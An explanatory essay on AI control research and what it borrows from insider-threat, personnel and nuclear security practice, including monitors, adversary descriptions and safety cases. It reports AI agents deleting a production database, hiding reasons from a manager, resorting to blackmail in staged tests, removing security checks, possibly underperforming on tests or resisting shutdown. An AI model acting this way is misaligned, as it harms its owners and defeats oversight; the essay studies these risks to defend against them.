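# Insider-threat ideas in AI control research: what was borrowed and where it fits

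## Why AI control researchers describe a model as an insider

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies how to prevent harm from an AI model even if the model is misaligned and trying to cause harm. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Much of the field's thinking comes from older security work on insiders, the trusted people that banks, armies and software firms have long had to protect themselves against. An insider might be a teller who steals from a customer's account, an engineer who sabotages code out of spite, or an analyst who copies secret files for a foreign state. Control researchers describe AI models as insiders because a company that deploys a model gives it passwords, files and tools, much as it would a new employee.

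PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, had an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) working inside its systems. When the agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine job, it responded by deleting the company's entire production database and the backups. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the chief executive blamed the agent's blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone.

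Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue the goals its developer intends, so they would want to know what in the agent's training made deletion an acceptable way around a login problem. Control researchers suppose that the agent had set out to destroy the database, and ask whether the company would still have one. PocketOS would not, since the missing confirmation step that let the accident through would have let an attack through as well.

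Control researchers also classify models by whether they could carry out a harmful plan against their developer. They call a model trusted if they judge it too weak to do so, and untrusted if it is capable enough that nobody can take its good behaviour for granted. Despite the name, the untrusted model is usually the one a company gives its important work. PocketOS could have had a trusted model read each command from the agent and hold every deletion until a person approved it. A person or model that checks an agent's actions in this way is called a monitor.

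### Who counts as an insider

Official definitions of an insider agree about access but have differed on whether the insider must intend harm. In the United States, an insider need not intend any. NIST's *insider threat*, a glossary entry from the federal standards agency, covers insiders who use their authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly" to harm the country's security, and the U.S. Department of Commerce defines insider risk in almost the same words. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Some insiders do harm through negligence, such as letting a stranger follow them through a secure door, and others by accident, such as mistyping an address and sending a confidential document to a competitor.

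NPSA, the UK government's technical authority for personnel security, came to this view later. It used to define an insider as someone who abused their legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or meant to. In May 2023 it widened the definition to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. It kept a separate term, "insider threat", for insiders who intend to cause harm or are likely to. NPSA's research had indicated that people could cause harm without meaning to, and a quick literature review showed that most other definitions were based on access.

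In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) complain that the new wording makes everyone an insider. They keep the older sense, in which an insider is a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Paul Martin once headed the body that became NPSA, and Sarah Mercer is at the Alan Turing Institute.

The choice of definition is mostly a matter of wording for a human workforce, but it determines whether a model counts as an insider at all. Under the older definition, someone must first show that an AI system can betray or exploit, and Martin and Mercer themselves doubt that language models have deceitful intentions in the human sense. Under the newer one, the PocketOS agent was an insider as soon as it had working credentials. The newer, wider definition is therefore more useful for AI. In this sense, an insider is a person or system that an organisation has trusted with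 access to things it values, and insider risk is the harm that may follow from that trust, whether or not the insider means harm.

That wording differs in one respect from the official texts, nearly all of which refer to a "person". The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Mitigation for U.S. Critical Infrastructure Entities* (2021) even says that insider threats are a human problem and so require a human solution. Martin and Mercer address this by replacing "person" with "entity" and leaving the rest of the definition alone. CISA has not gone that far. It revised its main insider guide on 9 September 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, but the new passages on AI deal with its use to manipulate or deceive employees. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) quotes several security executives who wanted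 the guide to cover AI agents as well. A month after the revision, CISA, NIST and the National Security Agency separately listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents go wrong, as Townsend (2026) describes in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

### Security from outsiders and security from insiders

Access is only part of why control researchers find the comparison so useful. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, has given the fullest explanation, based on the difference between how a technology company protects itself from its users and how it protects itself from its engineers.

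Users face fixed, automated limits. Facebook's code should never let someone read a stranger's private messages, whatever they type into the box for a new post. Amazon's cloud service should never let a customer open another customer's private storage, whatever program they run on a rented machine. There are too many users for employees to check each post or program first, so the protection has to hold for any input. Shlegeris calls systems that aim for this "manifestly safe".

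Engineers cannot work under limits like that. Some need administrator rights over the machines that hold users' data, and all of them write code that may later run with access to that data. So the company relies on other people to check what engineers do. A second engineer approves a sensitive command before it takes effect, and a colleague reviews new code before it reaches important systems. Some teams review every emergency command at a weekly meeting, a practice Shlegeris mentions in his Redwood Research survey of neighbouring fields, *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention*. These checks take human labour, but they are practical because the company has far fewer engineers than users. Engineers also get fewer attempts at an attack. An outsider who fails can open another account and try again, whereas an engineer who is caught may lose their job or be arrested.

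In practice, defences against insiders and outsiders overlap. Security staff investigate anomalies to find hackers who have already got in, and a well-run company gives its engineers narrow tools with pre-approved actions so that they seldom need raw access to a machine. Shlegeris describes a spectrum and worries about where AI companies are placing their own models on it. The security staff he talks to at these companies tend to picture AI workers as outsiders, confined to a small and carefully locked-down set of systems. He doubts that this will last, because a model that does an engineer's job will need something like an engineer's access, and static rules cannot cover everything that such access makes possible.

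Human insiders are manageable because there are few of them, but a company can run so many copies of a model at once that they outnumber its reviewers as heavily as users would. He therefore claims that AI workers combine the hard parts of the insider and outsider problems, since they need an insider's broad, fine-grained access and are as numerous as outsiders.

The claim about numbers is hard to dispute, but the claim about access is less certain, and Shlegeris says he may be wrong about it. Most software companies already deny their developers full control of live systems, even though granting it would speed up the work. They might likewise give agents separate roles, with one writing code in a sealed test environment and another allowed to release it. Some engineers think a company could get most of the benefit of AI workers while giving them a small fraction of the access. But Kahn (2026)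 reports in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* that John "Four" Flynn, the laboratory's vice president of security and privacy, thinks role-based permissions break down once a single agent does the work of many roles. Flynn wants permissions that change with the task. If that works, an agent might have few permissions at any moment but use many over the course of a day. Shlegeris would then be right about the breadth of access, though companies could still set tighter limits than he expects.

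A developer has some advantages over an employer. It can watch everything a model does, while employees go home, talk to each other and look things up on their own computers. It can also redesign the work and retrain the model to fit, without the complaints that new procedures cause among staff. But Redwood Research says that a developer knows less about a model's possible motives than an employer knows about those of its staff, and that copies of one model may all be disloyal at once.

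### How the comparison arrived

The idea reached AI research by two routes. One was a search by control researchers for useful ideas in other disciplines, which Shlegeris's survey describes. Ordinary computer security fits less well than one might expect, because its typical failures come from unexpected interactions between parts that people understand individually. In an SQL injection, for example, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the database executes part of the text as an instruction. An AI deployment has far fewer parts, and people understand them far less well. Safety engineering has the most methodical ways of arguing that a building or an aircraft will not fail, but hazards such as earthquakes do not deliberately exploit a design's weaknesses as an adversary would. Adversarial risk analysis, which uses game theory to plan measures such as randomised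 security at Los Angeles airport, comes closest in method. However, it works best when the defender knows roughly what the adversary can do, and defenders know less about what an AI can do.

Of the fields compared, insider protection most resembles AI control in the situation it deals with. A developer decides all the access a model gets, and each permission increases both productivity and risk, as it does with staff. The relationship also continues from day to day, so a model with hostile aims would have reason to avoid discovery, much as an embezzler does. The book Shlegeris recommends most is Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, an engineering text about letting a very large number of programmers work without any of them being able to do too much damage.

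The other route began with people who vet and supervise staff. Martin sketched the AI insider in a 2024 book on personnel security. In January 2025 he and Mercer made the case briefly in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, and the longer paper followed. They complained that few security practitioners were thinking about AI and few AI experts were thinking about insiders. Martin and Mercer divide protective measures into those applied before a person is trusted, those that operate once the person has access, and foundations such as governance and culture, then look for a machine equivalent of each. Most measures in the last two groups carry over with little change, but the checks made before trust, such as criminal record checks, have only loose analogues.

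Redwood mainly borrowed ideas about how to organize work, specifically who may do what and who has to approve it. Martin and Mercer borrowed the study of the individual, including vetting, continuing supervision and the search for early warning signs. Their assumptions also differ. Control researchers plan for a model that is deliberately working against them, while Martin and Mercer call language models bullshitters rather than liars, meaning that they are indifferent to whether what they say is true.

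Martin and Mercer concede that many personnel-security practices have only a limited basis in evidence. Shlegeris similarly thinks the field has no systematic way to tell whether a set of precautions is enough, and relies on checklists, common sense and some adversarial testing. Long use in banks and ministries is therefore weak evidence that a measure works on people, let alone on models.

By June 2026 the comparison had reached policy and industry. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) urged the US government to extend its insider programmes to the AI models now working on classified networks. Their policy memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, calls the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the one that human staff pose. That claim is stronger than their evidence, since most of the misconduct they list comes from research settings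 and they accept that it may not carry over to real use. On 18 June Google DeepMind announced a security plan that treats the company's own agents as potential rogue insiders (Shah and Flynn, 2026, *Securing the future of AI agents*). Rohin Shah, who leads its safety and alignment team, told Kahn that the plan borrows a lot from security practice, though "AI is systematically different from humans."

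### The objection that an AI is a tool

Some people who run corporate IT systems think it is a mistake to compare an AI model to an insider. They see AI as a tool, the next step in automation after scripts and macros, with a human administrator in control and no intentions of its own. In their view, treating it as an employee misunderstands how IT departments have always handled internal risk. They add that a properly aligned model may even be easier to manage than a person, because it will not plug in a USB stick found in the car park out of curiosity, and because a company can enforce a model's alignment but not an employee's.

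A company can write instructions for a model, but it cannot count on the model to follow them. For example, an engineer may tell a coding model to leave the security checks alone and later find that it has deleted them. Gary Barlet, of the security firm Illumio, warned US agencies not to rely on instructions as guardrails, according to MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*. Firm limits on what the model can do are more dependable, and choosing them is a large part of insider security.

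The American definition of an insider and NPSA's current one both include people who cause harm by accident, so the point about intentions matters less than it seems to. Unlike a macro, which runs the steps somebody wrote down, an agent has discretion. When the PocketOS agent met an obstacle, it took a destructive way round it, using permissions the company had given it.

Many companies have already adopted the label. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a Trellix survey of 600 chief information security officers, 78% of whom included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. The survey also found that 95% of the companies had linked an AI or autonomous system to an insider incident within a year, but that figure includes trivial cases as well as serious ones, and Trellix sells security products. Among companies with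 any insider incident, AI or autonomous systems accounted for an average of 28% of incidents, careless or accidental acts by people for 43%, and deliberate abuse by people for 29%.

The IT practitioners are right about much of what goes wrong today. DeepMind ran a prototype monitor over about a million coding tasks, and Kahn reports that most of the events it flagged involved no adversarial intent. The agent had misread its task or been overeager to finish it, much as a tool with badly chosen settings fails. The practitioners' argument is also strong against any safeguard that depends on an employee's fear of dismissal or prosecution. It is much weaker against a second signature or a restricted password, which can stop a harmful command whatever its cause. Researchers therefore have to justify borrowing each measure separately.

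An organisation would need the main borrowed ideas in roughly this order:

- a written description of the adversary that its defences must withstand
- an account of what turns a trusted person against an employer
- vetting before access, and limits on access afterwards
- a second person's approval for sensitive actions, with safeguards against collusion and, for AI, against a reviewer that is a copy of the model under review
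- audits of a selection of actions, when there are too many to examine
- screening for rare insiders, with an allowance for false alarms and for suspects that are copies of one model
- exercises in which a red team, people or models playing the adversary, tests the defences
- a procedure for what to do once suspicion falls on someone

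## Deciding what adversary to defend against

A design basis threat is a written description of the adversary that a facility's defences must withstand. It is standard in nuclear security, where no plant could hold off every conceivable attacker and its owner needs to know which ones it must be able to stop. In the United States, the description has been part of the regulations since 1979, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plants to defend against that adversary "with high assurance".

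### The attackers a nuclear plant must withstand

Under the current American rule, 10 CFR 73.1 (*Purpose and scope*), a nuclear plant guarding against sabotage must assume a violent assault by people with military training who are willing to kill or be killed and who know which equipment to destroy. They may attack in one group or several, through one entrance or several. They carry silenced automatic weapons and explosives, and may have boats as well as road vehicles. They may also have help from an insider who passes them information, disables the alarms or joins in the fighting. The plant must also prepare for vehicle bombs, a cyber attack and an "internal threat".

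The public text does not specify how many attackers a plant must withstand. An older version of the Code of Federal Regulations referred only to "several persons". Shlegeris quotes the rule in his Redwood Research survey. He wanted to know whether the number was ten or a thousand, and he guesses that it is secret.

In *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains how a government should arrive at such a description. Officials first gather intelligence on who might attack, then discard anyone who could not do serious damage. They may also discard an adversary who has neither the motive nor the intention to attack, but the IAEA urges caution when that adversary is highly capable. They may not discard an adversary on the grounds that existing defences would stop the attack, because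 the owner might later remove those defences if the description no longer called for them.

Officials then group the remaining attackers into types. Each type should have abilities that could realistically occur together, which rules out combining the worst features of every attacker on the list. Officials may raise the assumed abilities to allow for gaps in the intelligence, or lower them because the protection would cost too much. Finally, they adapt the description to the site.

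Attackers above the chosen level become mainly the government's responsibility. For example, World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that the revised American description of attackers covered attacks by land, water and internet but not by air. Aircraft came under a separate requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014), reactor operators had to establish procedures for specific aircraft threats under a 2009 rule.

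Once the description is settled, the owner works out how such attackers might proceed and designs defences to stop them. The regulator then judges the defences against those scenarios, partly through mock attacks. Neither has to estimate the chance of an attack this year. Attacks on nuclear plants are too rare to give a reliable rate, and an attacker can wait for a weak moment, such as a maintenance shutdown, that past averages would not reveal. A fixed description also gives both the same standard. Likelihood matters earlier, when officials decide which attackers are credible enough to include.

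### Passive, active and violent insiders

The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* covers insiders at more length. Insiders have at least one of three advantages over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. One may be enough. A manager at headquarters who rarely visits a plant could still use their authority to issue a false delivery order that sends material to the wrong place.

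An unwitting insider helps an adversary without realizing it, perhaps by clicking on a disguised link. A passive insider knowingly supplies information but does nothing else. An active insider takes part, for instance by stealing material or ignoring an alarm. Some active insiders rely on stealth and deceit, while others are also willing to use force against staff.

Different types of insider will accept different risks. The IAEA expects a passive insider to stop helping if they are likely to be identified. A non-violent active insider might risk someone noticing that material is missing, but probably wouldn't risk being identified as the thief, so they may steal slowly, in amounts too small for the plant's instruments to detect. Good records and cameras strongly deter both. A plant also needs guards and barriers to defend against insiders prepared to use force.

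A coding model cannot overpower a guard, but a company still needs to know how the model would act when discovery is likely. If a hostile model tries to avoid discovery, as Shlegeris expects, it resembles the non-violent active insider, and recording its actions would deter it somewhat. If the risk of discovery would not deter a model, or the model could finish before anyone responded, the company would have to block the harmful action in advance. An agent that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a document it has to read closely resembles the unwitting insider.

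### Assuming that the model is hostile

AI control researchers also begin with an adversary. They assume the model is hostile and ask whether the safeguards would hold. The IAEA similarly recommends considering a design basis threat for lower-risk nuclear sites if there is a highly capable adversary with unknown intentions. The developer of a capable model is in much the same position. Control researchers are stricter in one respect, because they treat a capable model as an adversary even if it appears to have no motive.

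Shlegeris doubted that physical security would be a very useful analogy, because he did not expect it to have a general method that AI researchers could adopt. The American regulation does look unpromising, since it gives only a finished description of the adversary. But the IAEA's guide sets out the steps for producing such a description, and several of them apply to models with little change. In particular, a company should not treat a model as harmless merely because its current monitors would catch it.

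*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a description of this kind for RobotCorp, an imaginary company that makes robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. The paper drafts a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one is meant to show that the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

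The assumed adversary writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer. It has read all the company's code, knows the whole review process, and can spread a harmful change over many submissions. But it cannot alter the system that tests the code or the records that link each change to an approved request. RobotCorp would plant harmful changes of the kind this adversary might make and count how many its checks caught, while keeping false alarms few enough for its reviewers to keep up with. The researchers had not yet gathered any of this evidence.

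Assuming hostility is useful mainly because the company does not have to determine the model's actual goals. Let *q* be the chance that a model is hostile, and *h* the chance that a hostile model would deliberately cause unacceptable harm despite the safeguards. The chance of such harm is *q* × *h*. Control researchers set *q* to 1 and try to reduce *h*. If a company can show that *h* is below 1 in 40,000, the chance of such harm is too, whatever the value of *q*. This holds only if the real model is no more capable than the assumed adversary.

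RobotCorp's target for harm from scheming, meaning the covert and intentional pursuit of goals the company does not share, is 1 in 40,000. With *q* set to 1, the safeguards alone have to meet that target. If the company could show that only one such model in 100 would scheme, safeguards that let harm through 1 time in 400 would be enough. But Barrett and colleagues know of no safety case that shows a model to be harmless in every setting because it is aligned, so RobotCorp has no sound basis for relaxing the requirement on its safeguards.

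It therefore ends up with much stronger protection than it may need. The extra protection requires money for tools and reviewers, and it makes the agent less useful when the agent has to wait for approval or a false alarm takes it out of service. The researchers acknowledge that they did not weigh these drawbacks against the expected gain in productivity. The IAEA treats that comparison as part of writing the description, and accepts that it may lead officials to assume a less capable attacker. A company should be more reluctant to assume a less capable model, because it may have nobody to turn to if the model exceeds the description, whereas a plant owner can look to the state for help with attackers above the agreed level.

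The assumption also leaves the company without an estimate of how likely harm is. A ceiling of 1 in 40,000 is compatible with a true figure of 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 50 million. The ceiling may be enough to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, but a manager choosing between another monitor for the agent and better protection against ordinary hackers needs to know how likely each kind of attack is.

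### When the description is wrong

Assuming too strong an adversary can make useful safeguards look worthless. Suppose RobotCorp is comparing two code review tools, one that catches 90 of 100 planted changes and one that catches 40. The first is clearly better against the adversary as written. But if someone adds, out of caution, that the model can rewrite test results, neither tool's results would count for anything, and the company could no longer tell which was worth buying. Only measures that do not depend on software, such as physical limits on a robot's movements, would still pass. RobotCorp might then give up on code review, even though the better tool would have stopped most attacks by a model that couldn't rewrite test results.

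RobotCorp largely controls whether the model can rewrite test results, because it decides what the agent may write to. Unlike a nuclear regulator, which cannot choose its attackers' weapons, a company can make some parts of its adversary description true by withholding permissions. RobotCorp should include the ability to rewrite test results in that description only if the agent has it or could plausibly get it.

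For some arguments, an overwhelming adversary is the right one to consider. Barrett and colleagues also examined the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a misaligned superintelligence would overpower any oversight. If that is correct, the sensible response is not to build one, but the argument doesn't help in choosing review tools for Gemini 2.5.

Defending against an adversary that is too weak gives false assurance. RobotCorp originally hoped to rely on a safety case that Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. They argued that Gemini 2.5 could not cause severe harm through scheming inside Google, because that would require both a basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of a highly skilled person. Their tests suggested that it did not have both. They reasoned that since staff under normal oversight cannot do that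 much damage without exceptional stealth, a model cannot either.

But a model works much faster than a person, so it might do the damage before anyone could respond, and then it would not need to hide. Suppose a company tests an agent for stealth, finds little, and gives it control of a live database. If the agent deletes the data overnight, reviewers will have a complete record in the morning, but too late to stop it. The tests may have been accurate, but the company prepared only for an adversary that needed stealth. The PocketOS agent destroyed a production database without needing it.

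Barrett and colleagues rejected the comparison with staff for this and other reasons, and plan to drop the whole argument from later versions of RobotCorp's case. They add that the argument will probably not work for the most capable systems, given how stealthily OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Measuring what a model can do

Security planners can estimate roughly what a human attacker can do, such as how much explosive one can carry or how long a fence will delay one, and these figures change little from year to year. Estimates of a model's abilities have to come from tests, which are less dependable. In the DeepMind case, the human scores used for comparison were so noisy that the result reversed on two of the five tasks. The tests were also not fully realistic, and a deployed agent may have tools and memory that the tested model lacked. A model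 might also recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

Shlegeris suggests that developers train a model to carry out a harmful task, such as writing code with a hidden flaw, and see how good it becomes. Employers can't do this with staff, so developers might be able to set a firmer upper bound on a model's ability than employers can on an employee's. However, the bound would apply only to the model tested, and its successor might be more capable.

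Nuclear descriptions change slowly by comparison. The IAEA suggests reviewing them every 12 to 18 months, with extra reviews after major events. American practice has sometimes been slower. The NRC (2005) was still proposing to add to its general regulations the requirements it had imposed on existing plants by order in April 2003. RobotCorp's safety case covers only three months, and the company must repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, the software around it or its permissions. Until the new version passes, it may propose code but not add code to the product. This rule is sensible, but a company that updates its agent every few weeks would spend much of its time retesting.

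RobotCorp also writes its own description of the adversary, whereas a nuclear plant receives one from the state. A company under pressure to deploy has a reason to assume a weaker adversary. It may also know too little to write a good description, since it did not build the model. Barrett and colleagues want developers to publish capability tests tied to a specific version of the model, in a form that customers can use to write the description.

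### Comparing an AI safety case with guidance on human insiders

The researchers also checked RobotCorp's safety case against NPSA's guidance on human insiders. Sabotage, the case's central concern, was important in both, but the researchers found several things they had neglected.

One was the theft of commercial secrets. The researchers had focused on harmful code getting into robots, and measured harm over the lifetime of the products. A leaked design could cost RobotCorp more than $10 million without making any robot dangerous. The agent would be well placed to leak one because its job requires reading the company's code.

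They also did not consider an agent that helps an outsider get into RobotCorp's systems or data. They assigned harm involving human malice to a separate safety case on misuse, which they did not write. They accept that this was reasonable for a research exercise but might be a serious mistake in a real safety case. Their rules assign each possible harm to one branch of the argument according to its main cause, and they did not test this on harms with mixed causes. If a hostile agent and a criminal work together, the teams covering scheming and misuse may each leave the problem to the other.

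This is a significant gap, because Martin and Mercer think the most dangerous human insiders are those recruited and directed by a capable outside group. They expect outsiders to subvert AI systems too, through hidden instructions or corrupted training data. Nuclear planners already allow for insiders and outsiders working together. The American rule describes an attacking force with inside help, and the IAEA wants attack scenarios to include such cooperation.

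The researchers had also not considered that an agent might influence RobotCorp's employees, or teach new skills to a malicious employee. NPSA's guidance helped them find threats they had missed when they thought only about the model. The exercise is limited evidence for borrowing from personnel security, since a small team worked on an invented company for 12 weeks and did not have time to follow up on its findings. But the omissions were basic, and a real company could check for them with little effort.

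The last difference concerns motivation, which NPSA holds is required for harmful behaviour, along with capability and opportunity. The safety case covers capability and opportunity but has little on motivation, because the researchers assumed from the start that the agent was misaligned. Under that assumption, RobotCorp doesn't have to make an argument about what the agent wants, but it also gets no help in making a hostile agent less likely.

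## What turns a trusted person, and whether it applies to a model

Much of what personnel security specialists know about motives comes from spies who were caught. Researchers read court records and press reports to work out why each person spied. A common list of motives is money, ideology, coercion and ego, which some writers shorten to MICE, as the magazine History Revealed explains. Employers can use such a list to look for warning signs, such as an engineer's unpaid debts or an analyst's loyalty to another country.

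### Why people spied

In *Cold War Spies*, Taylor and Snow (1997) gathered public information on 139 Americans charged with spying during or just after the Cold War. A typical case was Thomas Cavanagh, a Northrop engineer with serious money troubles. He offered radar documents for $25,000 to a man he thought was a KGB agent but who worked for the FBI.

Money was the main motive in over half of the cases. Ideology came second, and a few people spied to please a friend or lover, which Taylor and Snow call ingratiation. Blackmail played a part in only four cases. Some motives didn't fit any of these categories. William Kampiles, who had failed to become a CIA case officer, sold a classified document to the Soviet embassy in Greece. He hoped that the KGB would hire him and that the CIA would then want him as a double agent.

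*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people and groups them by when their espionage began. The table gives the share of each group with each main motive.

| Main motive | Taylor and Snow, 139 people | Herbig, began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 55.4% | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Ideology or divided loyalties | 23.7% | 22% | 18% | 35% |
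| Disgruntlement | 2.9% | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 5.8% | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | not separate | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Thrills, recognition and other | 12.2% | 1% | 3% | 1% |

Both sources suggest that money matters a great deal and that coercion is rare. Ego hardly ever appears as the main motive, although Herbig finds the wish for recognition increasingly common as a secondary motive.

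The finer differences are less reliable. Taylor and Snow attribute four cases mainly to disgruntlement, while Herbig attributes 17 to it among the 142 people who began before 1990. The two lists cover much the same period and must share many names, so most of the gap probably comes from how the researchers classified each case. Herbig says that classifying motives was a subjective judgement based on written sources, and that for some spies the only evidence was their own later excuses. In her most recent group, 45 of the 67 people had more than one motive. Divided loyalties have also risen since 1990 partly because the most recent group is defined more broadly, with more leaks, export offences and other crimes besides classic spying.

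Recruiters also make money look like a more important motive than it is. Intelligence officers learn to pay a source as early as possible, because a signed receipt makes the arrangement feel like a contract. A source who began out of conviction may therefore still have a record of payments. Jonathan Pollard seems to have started passing US Navy information to Israel out of sympathy for the country, but the promise of $30,000 a year soon attracted him as well.

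The most serious weakness is that nobody can study the spies who escaped notice. From 1976 on, at least 16 of the 139 people in Taylor and Snow's database telephoned the Soviet embassy or walked in to offer secrets, and the FBI was waiting for them. Aldrich Ames of the CIA, whose salary was $62,000, paid $540,000 in cash for a house. *Decision Analysis of Polygraph Security Screening*, an appendix to a US National Research Council report, describes many of the 139 as low-level staff who needed money and "naively tried to sell some secrets". If people desperate for cash blunder more often than committed believers, money will be a more common motive among the spies in these databases than among spies in general.

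### The critical path

Most people in debt never sell a secret, so a motive cannot explain why one employee acts and another does not. Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, try to explain the difference as a sequence. A person arrives with predispositions, such as a history of breaking rules, a drinking problem or friends in a hostile group. The person then experiences stresses, such as a bereavement, a demotion or a debt. Their behaviour begins to worry colleagues, and the organisation either ignores it or handles it badly. Risk grows as these factors accumulate, but good management or a change of circumstances can still interrupt the sequence.

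Chelsea Manning, who gave a huge number of classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010, is one of their examples. Manning had links to hackers before joining the army and had problems during her service. She posted a YouTube video of the inside of a secure facility and reacted violently to counselling about her performance. The army ignored her supervisor's recommendation to discharge her. It later took away her weapon but let her keep her access to classified files.

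An organisation can also do harm by overreacting. One company dismissed its chief information officer for using his position to monitor executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said afterwards that he did it because its security staff had treated him rudely and humiliated him.

To support the model, Shaw and Sellers cite an unpublished manuscript in which 92% of insiders had been through at least one bad event at work before they gave information to a foreign government. They also cite a study in which 20 of 24 convicted spies had difficulties with alcohol. But poor reviews and stressful offices are common, and neither figure comes with a matching one for colleagues who stayed loyal. If 90% of loyal staff had also had a bad event at work, the 92% figure would barely help an employer identify who might turn.

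The two researchers write that the ability to predict who will cause harm is "not well established", and they mainly recommend the critical path for assessing employees who have already attracted attention. PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre for personnel security, similarly calls it "a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model". The critical path gives a worried manager a useful list of questions, but it is poor evidence that anyone could have picked out Manning in advance from the other unhappy soldiers with access to the same files.

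### What might correspond in a model

A model has no debts, so the nearest thing to a financial motive is a goal someone has assigned it. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a model trading shares acted on an insider tip, although it had information that the company disapproved, and then hid the real reason from its manager. The model gained nothing personally, but its stated goal was to make money. Martin and Mercer argue that management's disapproval did not affect how it pursued that goal. Most employees, by contrast, would see that they might lose their jobs for making such a trade.

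Ideology has a closer counterpart in models, because training can give a model goals that nobody intended. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the comparison with human insiders "precise". It claims that the most dangerous human insiders sincerely hold a slightly wrong version of their employer's goals, and that they seem loyal and do valuable work until something unusual happens.

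The spy databases don't support that claim about people. Ideological spies were usually loyal to another country or cause. Frederick Hamilton, for example, gave American intercepts to Ecuador because he wanted to end its border dispute with Peru. Martin and Mercer also rank the most dangerous insiders differently, putting those directed by a capable outside group first.

It is plausible as a description of a model, though. Suppose training rewards a coding agent for finishing tasks, and the agent learns to put finishing ahead of its owner's rules. It will look like an excellent worker until a rule conflicts with finishing a task. The survey goes too far when it concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This conclusion follows only because the survey defines the threat as an agent that behaves correctly whenever someone evaluates it. A real agent with the same fault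 might well break a rule during testing.

Coercion and ego apply to a model only in their effects. An outsider can subvert a model through the text it reads, without having any hold over it. According to Martin and Mercer, flattery can also affect how well a model performs, as can saying please and thank you. An investigator would therefore have to look for the text that reached the model, rather than for a guilty secret or a missed promotion, as they might with a person.

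Most known human insiders turned after they joined, which is why supervisors watch for changes in people's lives, but a model may have an unintended goal from the start. It can also change later, when it is exposed to new data or when well-meaning developers keep editing its standing instructions, which Martin and Mercer call "prompt-rot". Prompt-rot resembles the last stage of the critical path because the organisation helps cause the problem. It should be easier to trace than a grievance if developers record their edits.

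### Warning signs and situations

Few of the signs on the critical path have an equivalent in a model. A model doesn't drink or fall into debt, and it has no resignation date after which an employer might watch it more closely. Martin and Mercer found no obvious parallel to the employee who turns hostile just before leaving. They thought an AI unlikely to become disaffected solely because it was about to be decommissioned. They may be right, but a model that isn't disaffected could still resist being switched off if shutdown would stop it from finishing its task.

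Martin and Mercer conclude that knowing what to look for is even harder with a model than with a person, and practitioners still struggle to find valid signs in people. A model's training data also probably includes every known insider case, so a hostile model might know which signs would give it away.

Even so, a developer can study the situations in which a model does harm without knowing what the model is like inside. The developer can put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail, such as whether there is a person it can ask for help. These tests would provide the comparison that research on human insiders lacks, since nobody can rerun Ames's career without the debts. Martin and Mercer think it might be possible to evaluate a model in a day, given enough resources.

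Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, from June 2025, reported that models resorted to blackmail in staged scenarios. Pistillo and colleagues cite this among their examples of behaviour that resembles a human insider's. Gomez then adapted measures from insider-risk practice to the same scenarios in a 2025 study. One was an escalation channel where the model could raise a concern.

Employers set up channels for raising complaints so that someone with a grievance has an alternative to leaking or sabotage. The idea is attractive for AI because a channel changes the situation for every copy of a model, and nobody has to work out beforehand which copies are disloyal. It can only help with a model that would accept another way of dealing with the problem, since a model set on doing harm could ignore it.

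### From staged scenarios to ordinary use

A staged scenario measures how often a model does harm once a particular situation arises. To estimate harm in ordinary use, a company also needs to know how often that situation arises. If an agent carries out *n* tasks, the situation arises in a share *s* of them, and the model does harm in a share *r* of those, the expected number of harmful acts is *n* × *s* × *r*.

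Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in 20% of staged runs, and a company gives it a million tasks a year. If a situation like the staged one comes up once in 100,000 tasks, the company should expect two cases of blackmail a year, and if it comes up once in 1,000 tasks, 200. The experiment gives the same 20% either way, so the company could find out which frequency is closer only from records of real work.

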